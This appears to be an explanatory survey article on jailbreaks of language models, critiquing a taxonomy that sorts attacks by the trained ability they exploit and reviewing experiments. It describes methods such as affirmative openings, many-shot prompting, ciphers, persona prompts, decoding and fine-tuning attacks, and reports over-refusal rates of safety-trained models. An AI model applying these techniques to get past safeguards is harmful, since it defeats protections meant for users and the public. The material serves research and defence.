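# Jailbreak attacks classified by the model ability they exploit, and attack prompt writing as a search problem

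## What a jailbreak is and how models learn to refuse

A jailbreak is an input that makes a language model produce content it was trained to refuse. The developers of chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude train their models to decline certain requests, such as those for help with fraud or weapons. An attacker might get around this training by rewording the request, setting it inside a story or adding a string of apparent nonsense. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, such attacks have become harder, but users can still sometimes get harmful outputs by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

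Jailbreaks differ greatly in how broadly they bypass a model's safeguards. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models. The company understood that the reason was a jailbreak of one of them, Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) described a demonstration that had found a few minor, already known software flaws. It distinguished this from a universal jailbreak, a method that bypasses a model's safeguards very broadly, which no tester had yet found. The distinction is real, although Anthropic had an obvious interest in making it, and a single successful prompt does not show whether a jailbreak is narrow or universal.

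In *Against The Achilles' Heel*, Lin, Mu and colleagues (2025) reviewed 129 papers on attacks and defences and proposed two approaches to understanding them. The first approach classifies common attacks by which of the model's trained abilities they exploit, instead of by their wording. Three of the four classes exploit the model's tendency to continue a text, its tendency to follow instructions, and abilities that carried over to languages or codes with weaker safeguards. The fourth class covers attacks that alter the model itself. The second approach treats writing an attack prompt as a search through possible texts for one that works. Any such search has a set of candidates, a score to improve and a step that turns current candidates into new ones.

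### Tokens and the stages of training

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes, for every token in its vocabulary, the probability that it comes next. A program picks one token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, until the response is complete. The probability of a whole response $y_1,\dots,y_m$ to a prompt $x$ is therefore a product of single steps:

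$$P(y_1,\dots,y_m \mid x)=\prod_{t=1}^{m}P(y_t \mid x, y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})$$

A model usually picks each token partly at random, so it can refuse a prompt one time and answer it the next. Each pick also depends on all the text before it, including the tokens the model has just produced. A response that opens with an apology therefore tends to become a refusal, while one that opens with "Sure" tends to become an answer.

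Those probabilities come from training, which developers carry out in stages. In pretraining, they feed the model a huge amount of text, much of it from the internet, and adjust its weights (the numbers that set the strength of the connections inside the network) so that it predicts the next token better. The result, called a base model, has learned grammar, facts, programming and many languages, and can continue almost any passage in the same style. However, it does not reliably answer questions. Given "How do I make pancakes?", a base model may well produce more cooking questions, because lists of questions are common on the web.

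Instruction tuning turns the base model, which continues text, into an assistant. Developers train it further on instructions paired with good responses, a technique called supervised fine-tuning. The model now answers the pancake question. It can also keep to a format, play a character or carry out a task with several conditions.

Safety training then teaches the model to refuse some of the instructions it has just learned to follow. Developers can train it to imitate examples that pair harmful requests with refusals. They also use reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), explained step by step in *From Tokens To Agents* (2026). People compare responses, and developers train a separate reward model to predict which response people will prefer. The language model then generates responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make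 high-scoring responses more likely. If people prefer a polite refusal to a guide to fraud, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests. Direct preference optimization skips the reward model and adjusts the weights directly from the comparisons. In practice, instruction training and safety training overlap, since one round of preference training can reward both helpful answers and refusals.

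The later training stages do not erase what the model learned in the earlier ones. According to Lin and colleagues, instruction tuning often overrides the model's tendency to complete a text, but that tendency persists and can interfere.

### Refusal as a learned behaviour

Starting with models that have had no safety training makes it easier to see what that training adds. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, took three base models of eight or nine billion weights each and trained each one to refuse in three ways: by imitating examples, by imitating examples that include reasoning about whether a request is safe, and by learning from pairs of preferred and rejected responses. They then sent each version 420 harmful prompts, some direct and the rest in one of six simple disguises, and had a separate model judge the responses.

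The base version of Llama 3.1, an open model from Meta, gave a harmful response to 65.5% of these prompts. The rate was 34.3% after imitation training, 6.7% after training with reasoning, and 1.2% after preference training. The two imitation methods used only 20,000 prompts, 4,000 of them from a safety dataset, which is far less text than pretraining uses. Preference training used a different set of about 11,000 prompts, so the data may explain part of the gap between methods. The improvement was much smaller on a second collection of 2,000 adversarial prompts, where the base model failed on 55.5% and the three trained versions failed on 47.8%, 45.3% and 21.8% respectively.

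A model that declines a request in one wording and answers it in another must still be able to answer it. Direct measurements also suggest that refusal training can leave a model's abilities intact, though the order of training matters. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) trained models both to decline questions beyond their knowledge and to refuse harmful requests. When the safety training came last, the models refused as intended and kept their general ability and factual accuracy, but both suffered substantially when it came first.

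Models also learn to refuse more than their developers want. In the experiment on Llama 3.1, the base model refused 6.0% of a set of harmless requests that sound alarming, while the versions trained to refuse turned down between 34.4% and 59.6%. Lin and colleagues call this overkill and give the example of a programmer who asks how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a program. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) explains that each training step on a harmful request paired with a refusal also raises the probability of refusal for other prompts that the model processes in a similar way. This allows a few thousand examples to cover requests that nobody wrote down, but it also makes the model refuse some harmless ones. In the early and middle phases of training, the probability of refusal reached about 10% even for ordinary prompts. The same reasoning suggests that models will fail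 to refuse harmful requests that they process very differently from anything in the safety data.

The survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) describes studies that found a direction in the model's internal activity associated with refusal. Strengthening or weakening that direction made the tested models refuse more or less often. The survey also covers work in which safety behaviour depended disproportionately on the first few tokens of the response. Both results fit the view that refusal is a thin layer, though the survey limits them to the models tested.

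Describing refusal as a layer added on top of pretraining also misses that pretraining affects how well refusal survives later training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) trained copies of the same model on either web text or safety-related text in the last stretch of pretraining, then put both through identical later training. The copy trained on safety text lost less of its refusal behaviour under preference training, even though it had not been uniformly more likely to refuse at the start. The effect also appeared when the later training consisted of mathematics problems.

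### Adversarial examples, prompt injection and red teaming

Jailbreaks are related to an older kind of attack, the adversarial example. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) taxonomy by Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), defines an adversarial example as a modified input that makes a model misclassify or misbehave. Researchers demonstrated adversarial examples against spam filters in 2004. Around 2013, two groups independently found an efficient way to compute them, and researchers soon learned that a change too small for a person to notice could make an image classifier mistake one object for another. Such an attack causes an error, such as labelling a picture of a cat "dog", whereas a jailbroken model may give a competent answer that its developer had prohibited.

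Prompt injection exploits the fact that a model receives trusted instructions and untrusted text in a single stream. For example, a user might ask an assistant to summarise a web page that contains a hidden line telling the assistant to end with a poem about cats. If the poem appears, the injection has worked, even though the output contains nothing forbidden. The attacker here is whoever wrote the page, and they have hijacked the user's task. In a jailbreak, the attacker is normally the user, who tries to get past the model's own refusal. An attack can be both, for instance when the hidden line asks for something the model would ordinarily decline.

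Red teaming is structured testing, often by the developer or by invited outsiders, to find flaws before others exploit them. It is not itself a type of attack, but red teams use jailbreaks, injections and adversarial examples.

NIST defines a jailbreak as an attack through prompting, and calls retraining a model until it stops refusing "fine-tuning circumvention". Lin and colleagues include such retraining in their classification of jailbreak strategies, under model manipulation. Under NIST's definition, attacks in that class are not jailbreaks, although they achieve the same result.

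### White-box and black-box access

An attacker's options depend on their access to the target, the model under attack. White-box attackers can read the target's weights and compute its gradients, which indicate how a small change in the input would shift the output. Anyone who downloads an open-weight model has this access. Black-box attackers can only send inputs and read outputs, like customers of a commercial chatbot. Vassilev and colleagues add a grey area between the two, which includes attackers who know a model's design but not its weights.

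White-box access is the stronger assumption, and defenders study it as a worst case. It also matters for closed models, because an attacker can develop an input on an open model and then send it to a closed one. These transfer attacks sometimes succeed.

### The attack success rate

Researchers report the strength of an attack as an attack success rate (ASR), the share of test requests for which a judge records a success. The judge may be a rule that looks for stock phrases of refusal, a trained classifier, another language model or a person, and judges make mistakes. In the simplest version the attacker gets one attempt per request. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, write out the general version, which allows up to $K$ attempts:

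$$\mathrm{ASR}_{J,K}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\left[\text{some attempt } t\le K \text{ has } J(q_i,y_{it})=1\right]$$

Here $n$ is the number of requests, $q_i$ is the $i$-th request and $y_{it}$ is the target's response on attempt $t$. The judge $J$ returns 1 for a success and 0 otherwise. The bracketed term is 1 if at least one attempt on that request succeeded.

Take a cookery company that has trained its assistant to refuse requests for pancake recipes. A tester has ten such requests and makes five attempts at each, with these invented results:

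| Request | Successful attempts (of five) | Counts at K = 1 | Counts at K = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1st, 4th | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 3rd | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1st, 3rd | 1 | 1 |
| 5 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 2nd | 0 | 1 |
| 7 | 5th | 0 | 1 |
| 8 | none | 0 | 0 |
| 9 | 4th | 0 | 1 |
| 10 | none | 0 | 0 |

With one attempt each, the ASR is 2/10, or 20%. With five attempts each, it is 6/10, or 60%, even though only 8 of the 50 responses (16%) contained a recipe. The assistant and the attack are the same in both cases.

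If every attempt has the same independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of at least one success in $K$ attempts is $1-(1-p)^K$. For $p=0.16$ and $K=5$, this is 58%, close to the toy result. With a 1% chance per attempt, the chance of at least one success in 90 attempts is about 60%.

Sending the same request many times can be enough to get past a real model's refusals. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues sent 50 unaltered harmful requests to Llama 2, an older Meta model, without applying a jailbreak. With one response per request, none of their three judges recorded a success. With 100 responses per request, a language model that graded each response for refusal, detail and persuasiveness recorded a success on half of the requests, while a keyword rule recorded one on all 50. Some of the responses were incoherent or off topic, so the keyword figure certainly overstates the success rate.

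Real attempts do not follow the simple formula exactly. VentureBeat reported figures that Anthropic published in February 2026 for prompt injection against Claude Opus 4.6 in a graphical interface without added safeguards. The success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. If each attempt had an independent 17.8% chance, at least one of 200 would almost certainly succeed. Either some cases were far harder than others, or attempts on the same case tended to fail together.

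Published comparisons do not always account for this. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) examines a study that reported an ASR of 89% for one attack and 31% for another on the same model. The first figure was based on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. With 392 tries, a request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once. The second attack was an automatic search that went through 500 candidate prompts for each request but was scored only on the last, so a fairer test would have counted the best response across 392 of them.

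## Survey evidence: sorting attacks by the ability they exploit

The idea that a jailbreak works because of how developers train models is older than the survey by Lin and colleagues. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) proposed that safety training fails in two ways, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalization.

Competing objectives arise because developers train one model to do several things: predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. An attacker can write a prompt for which a refusal would be an implausible continuation of the text, or would disobey an instruction that looks harmless. Earlier training discouraged both. Wei and colleagues point out that this conflict is part of the very quantity that developers optimise during RLHF. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI assistant, that quantity has roughly this form:

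$$\mathrm{reward}(x,y)\;-\;\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)\;+\;\gamma\,\log\pi(\text{pretraining text})$$

Here $\pi$ is the model in training and $\pi_0$ is the model before this stage. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much their token probabilities differ, and $\beta$ and $\gamma$ set how much each term counts. The reward can favour refusals, but the other two terms always pull the model towards its earlier behaviour, and for some prompts they may outweigh the reward.

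Mismatched generalization arises because pretraining covers far more kinds of text than safety training does. A model may learn to decode an unusual encoding even if its training included no refusals in that encoding. It can then answer a harmful request written in that encoding as it would a harmless one.

Wei and colleagues tested these ideas by using them to design new attacks. For some attacks, they also built a control version without the element thought to make the attack work. For example, asking GPT-4 to open its response with enthusiastic agreement worked on seven of 32 harmful requests, while asking it to open with a plain greeting worked on two. The samples are small, but this is better evidence than sorting known attacks after the fact, because attacks designed from a wrong explanation could have failed. Wei and colleagues call the support for their hypotheses indirect because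 they could not inspect the training or the weights of GPT-4 and Claude.

Lin and colleagues divide competing objectives into two classes, according to whether safety training conflicts with text completion or with instruction following. They make mismatched generalization a third class, which they call generalization glide, and add a fourth for attacks on the model itself. Each class has three subclasses.

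| Class | Subclasses | Where the ability comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Completion compliance | Affirmative openings, context switching, in-context learning | Pretraining |
| Instruction indirection | Euphemism, output constraints, simulated scenes | Instruction tuning |
| Generalization glide | Languages, ciphers, personas | Pretraining and instruction tuning together |
| Model manipulation | Decoding, activations, fine-tuning | No training stage; the attacker has access to the model's settings or weights |

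### Completion compliance

These attacks exploit the tendency to continue a text, which models acquire in pretraining, so they should also work on base models, as Lin and colleagues note.

In an affirmative-opening attack, the attacker makes the response, or the text leading into it, begin with agreement, so that an answer is the most likely continuation. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) explain why safety training misses this case in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. People who write example refusals start refusing at the first word, since it would be odd to write a response that begins to comply and then stops. In reinforcement learning, the model is trained on its own responses, and once it has learned to open with a refusal, it rarely produces a compliant opening for the reward model to penalise. Training therefore does little to change what the model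 does after such an opening.

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) examined the mechanism in small open models by inserting an affirmative opening directly into the response. The models' internal activity still marked the request as harmful, which was inevitable because a model processes the prompt before the inserted words. A more informative test blocked the model from using the inserted opening while writing the early part of its response. In a base model with 1.5 billion weights and no safety training, this reduced the share of harmful continuations from 64% to 25%. Blocking an equal amount of attention to other text left the share at 64%. The opening seems to work through ordinary text continuation, as the classification by Lin and colleagues implies, though the evidence comes from models far smaller than commercial ones.

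*ShallowDefend* (2026) still treats it as established that refusal depends on the first few tokens of a response. However, developers can train models to keep resisting further into a response. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a staged form of preference training suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training between the 20th and 100th tokens.

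Context-switching attacks use a row of symbols, a change of subject or a new task to signal that one text has ended and another has begun. Web pages contain many such breaks, and the text after a break often has little to do with the text before it. A model that has learned this may give less weight to what came earlier, including the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Lin and colleagues describe this as a distraction and do not separately explain why safety training fails to prevent it. Perhaps safety examples seldom place a harmful request after such a break.

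In-context learning is a model's ability to learn a task from a few examples in the prompt. Lin and colleagues trace it to parallel patterns and long-range dependencies in pretraining text. An attacker supplies examples in which an assistant complies with forbidden requests, sometimes in order of increasing risk, which makes another compliant answer more likely. Safety data that consist of single requests and refusals would not cover such prompts.

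Adding the missing cases to the safety data may not be enough. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that training a model to refuse some kinds of unfinished harmful text made it more vulnerable to most other kinds. The paper suggests that this happens because an abrupt refusal conflicts with the model's pretrained tendency to continue a text coherently.

### Instruction indirection

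Lin and colleagues argue that following instructions, which models learn to do through instruction tuning, can conflict with detecting harmful intent, particularly when a prompt imposes many constraints.

Euphemism replaces telltale words with indirect ones or rearranges the sentence. If a cookery assistant refuses to give pancake recipes, a tester might ask about flat breakfast cakes that people toss in a pan. The assistant can work out what the tester means, but if safety training tied refusal to the usual wording, the refusal may not carry over. *HARC* (2026) suggests one possible reason. It reports that the internal directions for harmfulness and for refusal diverge in certain layers of two open models, so a model could represent a request as harmful without refusing it. This is still a hypothesis about why particular jailbreaks work. Kwon notes that rewording the prompt can also weaken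 the harm signal itself, which an inserted opening cannot do.

Output constraints specify what form the answer must take. Some set the style, for example by requesting an encyclopedia article or by banning the apologetic words that usually start a refusal. Others set the task, such as summarising or translating a harmful text instead of answering a question about it. Lin and colleagues cite experiments in which models handled the same harmful material less safely when summarising and translating than when answering open questions. The researchers attributed this to an uneven mix of tasks in the safety data, a more specific explanation than most for this class of attack.

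In a simulated-scene attack, the attacker asks the model to imagine a situation and report what happens in it. The scene may be a story whose characters discuss the forbidden subject, or a computer program that the model pretends to run, with the sensitive word split into pieces that the program joins together. Lin and colleagues suggest that having to track a complicated scene and meet complicated output requirements makes the model more likely to overlook the harmful purpose.

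### Generalization glide

Models often apply what they learned in one setting to others their developers did not have in mind. A model trained mostly on English can answer in a language it has seen little of, using facts it learned in English. Safety training may not carry over as far. The name "generalization glide" refers to attackers gliding past the safeguards on these abilities.

In a language attack, the attacker translates a request into a language with little training data, sends it to the model and translates the answer back. Good safety data are hard to obtain in such languages. In one study that Lin and colleagues describe, multilingual safety training reduced the rate of harmful responses by 10–30% in well-represented languages but by less than 10% in poorly represented ones. The researchers suspected that the difficulty begins in pretraining.

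Ciphers disguise the text of a request. Lin and colleagues include in this category letter substitutions, standard computer encodings, deliberate typing errors and codes that the model invents itself. Models learn many codes from pretraining text and learn through instruction tuning to act on what they decode, but safety datasets contain few encoded requests. These attacks require a fairly capable target. Wei and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to understand encoded requests that GPT-4 could follow.

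Persona attacks, which Lin and colleagues call personification, treat the model as a person or ask it to act as one. The attacker may assign it an unscrupulous character, claim special authority over it, or try to persuade it with arguments and emotional appeals. During pretraining, the model learns how people talk and behave, and instruction tuning lets it play a part on request. Safety training can cover only some of the many possible characters.

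### Model manipulation

In this class, the attacker leaves the request as it is and changes how the model processes it. Developers do safety training on one set of weights and usually assume ordinary text generation settings. An attacker who can change the weights or the settings is no longer using the system the developers trained.

Decoding attacks change how the program picks each token from the model's probabilities. A refusal may be the most likely response under the default settings, but other settings make the program pick a different opening more often. Lin and colleagues cite research that found that many open models are aligned only under their default settings. Attackers who can read the probabilities can also shift them directly towards an opening that agrees to the request.

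Activation attacks alter a network's activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. An attacker who has the weights can steer the response by adding a fixed set of values to the activations at each step. The direction associated with refusal, described in the previous section, is an obvious one to use.

Fine-tuning attacks train the model further on a small set of harmful requests and answers. In the studies that Lin and colleagues summarise, harmful response rates rose from under 10% to over 80%, while scores on general benchmarks did not fall. Some of these studies used closed models, whose developers sell fine-tuning as a service. In some cases, fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened refusals, so a customer can weaken them by accident.

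### Three attacks on a pancake assistant

Sorting an invented attack is a good way to test how definite the classes are. Lin and colleagues give no procedure for this, but their descriptions suggest one. The first step is to check whether the attacker changes anything other than the input. If not, the next step is to identify the parts of the input that make a difference and ask what the model must be able to do for each part to work.

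Suppose a tester sends the cookery assistant five made-up exchanges in which an assistant provides recipes for waffles and crêpes, then asks for a pancake recipe. The tester has changed only the input. The assistant refuses the request without these exchanges, which work by setting up a pattern for the model to continue. A base model could also continue the pattern. This attack belongs to the in-context learning subclass of completion compliance.

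Another tester downloads an open-weight copy of the assistant, asks for a pancake recipe in plain words and tries different rules for picking tokens until the response no longer opens with a refusal. The input stays the same, so this is a decoding attack, a type of model manipulation. But it also depends on the model continuing a compliant opening, the ability that completion compliance exploits.

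A hybrid attack is harder to classify. Suppose a tester writes the request in a letter code and asks for an answer that begins with enthusiastic agreement. Reading the code requires an ability from the generalization glide class. The requested opening exploits two more abilities, as Wei and colleagues explain for attacks of this type. The model writes the opening because it follows instructions, and a refusal is then unlikely because the model is continuing a text that begins with agreement. The attack therefore draws on three of the four classes.

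The tester could try to find the most important ingredient by removing one at a time. In an invented example with 20 attempts each, the plain request never works, the code alone works twice, the opening alone works three times, and the two together work 12 times. If the ingredients acted independently, the pair would have worked about five times. Most of the successes come from the combination, so filing the attack under either ingredient would hide the main reason it works.

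*Tricking LLMs into Disobedience* (2023) observed that a single attack often combines techniques, and the strongest attacks that Wei and colleagues built were combinations. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) treats combining techniques as a case of mismatched generalization, because safety training may cover each technique separately and still miss the combination.

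Later projects handle hybrid attacks in different ways. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from the industry consortium MLCommons, uses fixed rules to assign every attack to one category. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) records an attack as a combination of simpler techniques, an approach that suits the coded pancake request better.

### Inconsistencies in the scheme

Lin and colleagues sometimes apply their classes inconsistently. They discuss presenting a harmful request as a classification task in JSON, a structured data format, under in-context learning, which belongs to completion compliance. They discuss what appears to be the same attack under output constraints, which belongs to instruction indirection. Both passages cite "Wei et al. (2023)". Two papers in the reference list fit this citation, so the passages could conceivably refer to different work, but the descriptions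 match. Either placement is defensible, since the model both completes a structure and obeys an instruction about format, but the scheme has no rule for choosing between them.

Lin and colleagues also split role play between two classes, instruction indirection and generalization glide. They introduce instruction indirection with a well-known prompt that asks the model to play a character free of all rules, and they also include simulated scenes in this class, such as imagining the thoughts of a scientist at work. They place personas under generalization glide, even though they elsewhere list role play among the abilities that instruction tuning provides. *Guarding the Guardrails* (2025) avoids the split by keeping impersonation and fictional scenarios in one family.

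Euphemism also overlaps with other categories. Its examples include misspelling sensitive words, though the survey also treats typing errors as a kind of cipher, and translating part of a request, though the language subclass consists entirely of translation. The survey classifies a program that splits a sensitive word into pieces as a simulated scene, although Lin and colleagues say that models learned the necessary string handling from code.

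Lin and colleagues appear to have misclassified PAIR, an automatic method in which one language model rewrites prompts for another. Their text and summary table both list it under activation manipulation, but PAIR only sends text to the target model and doesn't manipulate its activations. Elsewhere, they correctly describe it as a method for searching through prompts.

More fundamentally, the model manipulation class groups attacks by what the attacker can reach, such as the decoding settings or the weights, and not by the model ability they exploit. The pancake example with altered decoding therefore belongs in one class by access and another by ability. Lin and colleagues nearly acknowledge this when they discuss attacks that change probabilities to force an affirmative opening and refer the reader back to completion compliance. It would be cleaner to record access and ability separately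 for every attack.

Despite these inconsistencies, the twelve subclasses are still a useful guide to what kinds of weakness to look for. But it is risky to count attacks by class or compare average success rates between classes, because two careful readers could sort the same attacks differently. For *JailbreakLens* (2024), a tool for analysing jailbreak prompts, three people labelled the parts of each prompt separately and then settled their differences. Lin and colleagues describe no such check, so nobody knows how often readers would agree on their classes.

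### Is the scheme more fundamental than others?

Lin and colleagues consider a classification by ability "more fundamental" but do not define the term. A reasonable reading is that the classes correspond to causes, so that knowing an attack's class lets one predict which models it will work on and which defences will stop it.

The scheme implies that affirmative openings should influence a base model, and Kwon found that they do. It also implies that a cipher should fail against a model that cannot read it. Sorting attacks by wording would give no reason to expect either result.

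The scheme is less useful for defences. Qi and colleagues argue that inserted openings, optimised suffixes, altered decoding and fine-tuning attacks all work because safety training changes little beyond the first few tokens of a response. These attacks fall into two of the scheme's classes, completion compliance and model manipulation. When they forced a base version of Llama 2 to begin its responses with a refusal phrase, the rate of harmful responses fell from 68.6% to 2.1% with the most effective phrase, so a refusing first line achieves much of what safety training does. They then trained a model on responses that start out harmful and turn into refusals, which made it more robust to inserted openings, optimised suffixes and altered decoding. That one defence works across both classes suggests that, at least for these attacks, the depth of safety training matters more than which class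 an attack belongs to.

Lack of coverage explains language attacks and ciphers better than shallow training does, because the model may never begin to refuse them. A single explanation therefore seems unlikely to cover every jailbreak, and an attack's class could be a good guide to some defences but not to others.

Comparison with a similar taxonomy also counts against the stronger claim. In *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025) start from the same two failure modes and say that their scheme offers "a deeper understanding" of model behaviour. They put in-context examples under competing objectives, and both inserted openings and altered decoding under mismatched generalization. Wei and colleagues, however, had explained requested openings by competing objectives. They had also put synonyms, split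 words and unusual output formats under mismatched generalization, but Lin and colleagues moved all three to instruction indirection. Each arrangement has a plausible explanation. Choosing between them would require evidence about what happens inside the model or how well defences against one attack work against another, which descriptions of attacks don't provide.

### Extending the scheme to images

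Lin and colleagues also claim that their classification extends to other kinds of input. However, their survey's chapter on models that accept both pictures and text sorts attacks by whether the attacker manipulates the text, the image or both, instead of using the four classes. For models that generate pictures, the chapter concentrates on how attackers get past filters. Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs & VLMs*, likewise sort image attacks mainly by how the attacker alters the input.

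Some image attacks would fit anyway. If a tester photographs a handwritten request for a pancake recipe, the assistant has to read text in an image, an ability that its safety training may have covered thinly. This is very similar to a cipher attack. Lin and colleagues also describe an experiment in which a picture related to a harmful question made an open model much more likely to answer it. The experimenters suggested that the part of the model linking pictures to language had received no safety training, which would be another case of mismatched generalization. *From LLMs to MLLMs* (2024) applies both of the original failure modes to models that take images.

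Other image attacks are hard to sort by ability. Pixels can vary almost continuously, so an attacker can compute an adversarial example, a slightly altered picture that pushes the model towards a harmful response. Such attacks seem to exploit oversensitivity to small changes rather than a useful ability. Peláez-González and colleagues add a category for poor robustness that covers these cases in both text and images.

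Sorting attacks by weakness can still reveal gaps in the research. When Peláez-González and colleagues applied their categories to images, they found no published attack that exploited competing objectives across text and image, and they proposed this as a research topic. Sorting by ability could reveal similar gaps, but someone would first have to classify the known image attacks that way, which Lin and colleagues did not do.

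### What a literature review can establish

A review of 129 papers can show that researchers have published many kinds of attack and that each kind has succeeded against some model under some conditions. The twelve subclasses clearly meet that standard. A review can also show that techniques with different names exploit the same weakness, which may keep defenders from treating them as unrelated.

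The survey is much weaker evidence about how common or how strong the classes are. Lin and colleagues give the number of papers in their introduction but no rule for choosing them. Researchers also have more reason to publish an attack that works than one that fails, so a class may look successful partly because failed attacks went unreported. The evidence is also dated, because many of the attacks in the survey succeeded against models that developers have since replaced. The journal version appeared in February 2025, but Lin and colleagues first posted the survey in April 2024, and their monthly chart of papers stops in March 2024.

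Lin and colleagues nevertheless compare the classes. They say completion compliance is losing effectiveness while generalization glide achieves high success rates, but give no figures alongside these claims. The studies used different targets, judges and numbers of attempts, and any of these differences can greatly change a success rate. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026), a project that rebuilds published attacks as working software, notes that the attacks depend on subtle choices in how researchers run the model and judge its responses. The survey does reproduce results from two studies that tested several attacks on the same models, but those results rank individual methods, so they are little help in comparing whole classes.

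A review also cannot determine why an attack works. A prompt may combine a story, a format and an affirmative opening, and its inventor may credit the story when the opening was the main reason the attack succeeded. To find out, a researcher has to change one part of the prompt, or one ability of the model, and hold everything else fixed.

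## Experiments that test one ability at a time

A controlled test of a jailbreak keeps the harmful request the same and changes one thing around it. For example, if a prompt in Morse code works because safety training didn't cover Morse code, it should fail on a model that cannot read Morse, and the same prompt in plain English should fail on every model. Researchers have run such comparisons for most of the classes that Lin and colleagues describe. Many of the best date from 2023 and 2024 and tested models such as GPT-4 and Claude 2, so their success rates are out of date. Their evidence about causes is less dated, and some newer studies have re-examined the same weaknesses.

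### Many examples in one prompt

In-context learning, a subclass of completion compliance, has had the most thorough test. For *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024) filled a prompt with invented exchanges in which an assistant complies with harmful requests, then added a new request at the end. Five exchanges had no effect on Claude 2.0, but 256 worked consistently. In a separate test with yes-or-no questions about malign personality traits, about 128 exchanges were enough for the attack to work on all five models tested.

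They also measured how the probability of a harmful response changed with the number of examples, and found a power law:

$$-\mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\text{harmful response}\mid n\text{ examples})\right]=C\,n^{-\alpha}+K$$

The left side is the average negative logarithm of the probability of a particular harmful response, so a lower value means a more effective attack. $C$ sets the starting level, $\alpha$ sets how quickly the examples take effect, and $K$ is the level below which the value cannot fall, however many examples are added.

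Suppose the forbidden response is a pancake recipe, with invented values of $C=8$, $\alpha=0.5$ and $K=0$. The table gives the recipe's probability under the formula, and shows how it changes if safety training doubles $C$ or if there is a floor of $K=2$.

| Examples | C = 8, K = 0 | C = 16, K = 0 | C = 8, K = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0.00001% | 0.005% |
| 4 | 1.8% | 0.03% | 0.2% |
| 16 | 13.5% | 1.8% | 1.8% |
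| 64 | 36.8% | 13.5% | 5.0% |
| 256 | 60.7% | 36.8% | 8.2% |

An attacker can cancel a doubling of $C$ by supplying four times as many examples, even though the doubling has a large effect when the prompt contains only one. The floor keeps the probability from exceeding 13.5%, however many examples the attacker supplies.

Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training had the weaker kind of effect, raising $C$ but leaving $\alpha$ roughly unchanged. Training a model to respond harmlessly to this attack, using prompts with up to ten examples, had the same effect. A model that passes a test with short prompts could therefore still fail with long ones.

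Two findings suggest that in-context learning is the cause. On harmless tasks such as trivia and logic questions, the models' performance also followed a power law as the number of examples grew. Anil and colleagues call this "some evidence" of a common mechanism, and that caution seems right, because two processes can follow similar curves for different reasons. A comparison between topics gives stronger evidence. When the final request concerned deception, examples about discrimination alone did not work, while examples from many topics other than deception worked about as well as examples of deception. A long prompt full of compliant answers was therefore not enough, and the model had to generalise from varied examples, as it would in learning any other task.

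However, an explicit instruction can evidently outweigh a very long pattern of examples. A prompt with 205 examples succeeded 61% of the time on deception requests, but only 2% of the time when the experimenters surrounded it with a written warning. Placing examples of refusals before the prompt instead lowered the rate only to 54%.

*Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) found the same power law in Llama 3.1 8B, a newer open model. Xhonneux and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning, Can It Break Safety?*, partly disagree. In their tests on Llama models, examples made harmful output more likely, but the probability levelled off and the attack failed even with a very large number of examples. The formula predicts this when $K$ is well above zero, so both results may be correct for models with different values of $K$.

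Affirmative openings, which exploit the same tendency to continue a text, still work on recent models. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 models, both standard models and reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering. Writing the start of the model's response for it multiplied the attack success rate by 3.4 on average.

### The same text under different tasks

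Instruction indirection is harder to isolate, because rewording a request can change its meaning. In *Safety Alignment in NLP Tasks*, Fu, Li and colleagues (2023) avoided this problem by keeping the harmful text fixed. They collected 6,985 harmful documents from jailbroken models and presented them to Llama 2 in eight ways, such as asking for a summary, a translation or corrected capitalization.

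The smaller of the two Llama 2 models summarised about 26% of the documents but translated only about 8%. Google's Gemini summarised 28 of 100 documents and translated four. These appear to be the experiments behind the survey's remark that models handle harmful material less safely when summarising and translating. In the experiments themselves, however, translation was the most guarded of the eight tasks.

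Fu and colleagues suggest that developers tune models to be helpful on many kinds of task but concentrate safety training on open questions. Consistent with this, the models corrected the capitalization of harmful documents more often than they translated them, even though correcting capitalization reproduces the entire document. Compliance depended more on the type of task than on how harmful the output would be. A direct test would train copies of one model on safety data with different mixtures of tasks and check whether the differences in compliance between tasks changed.

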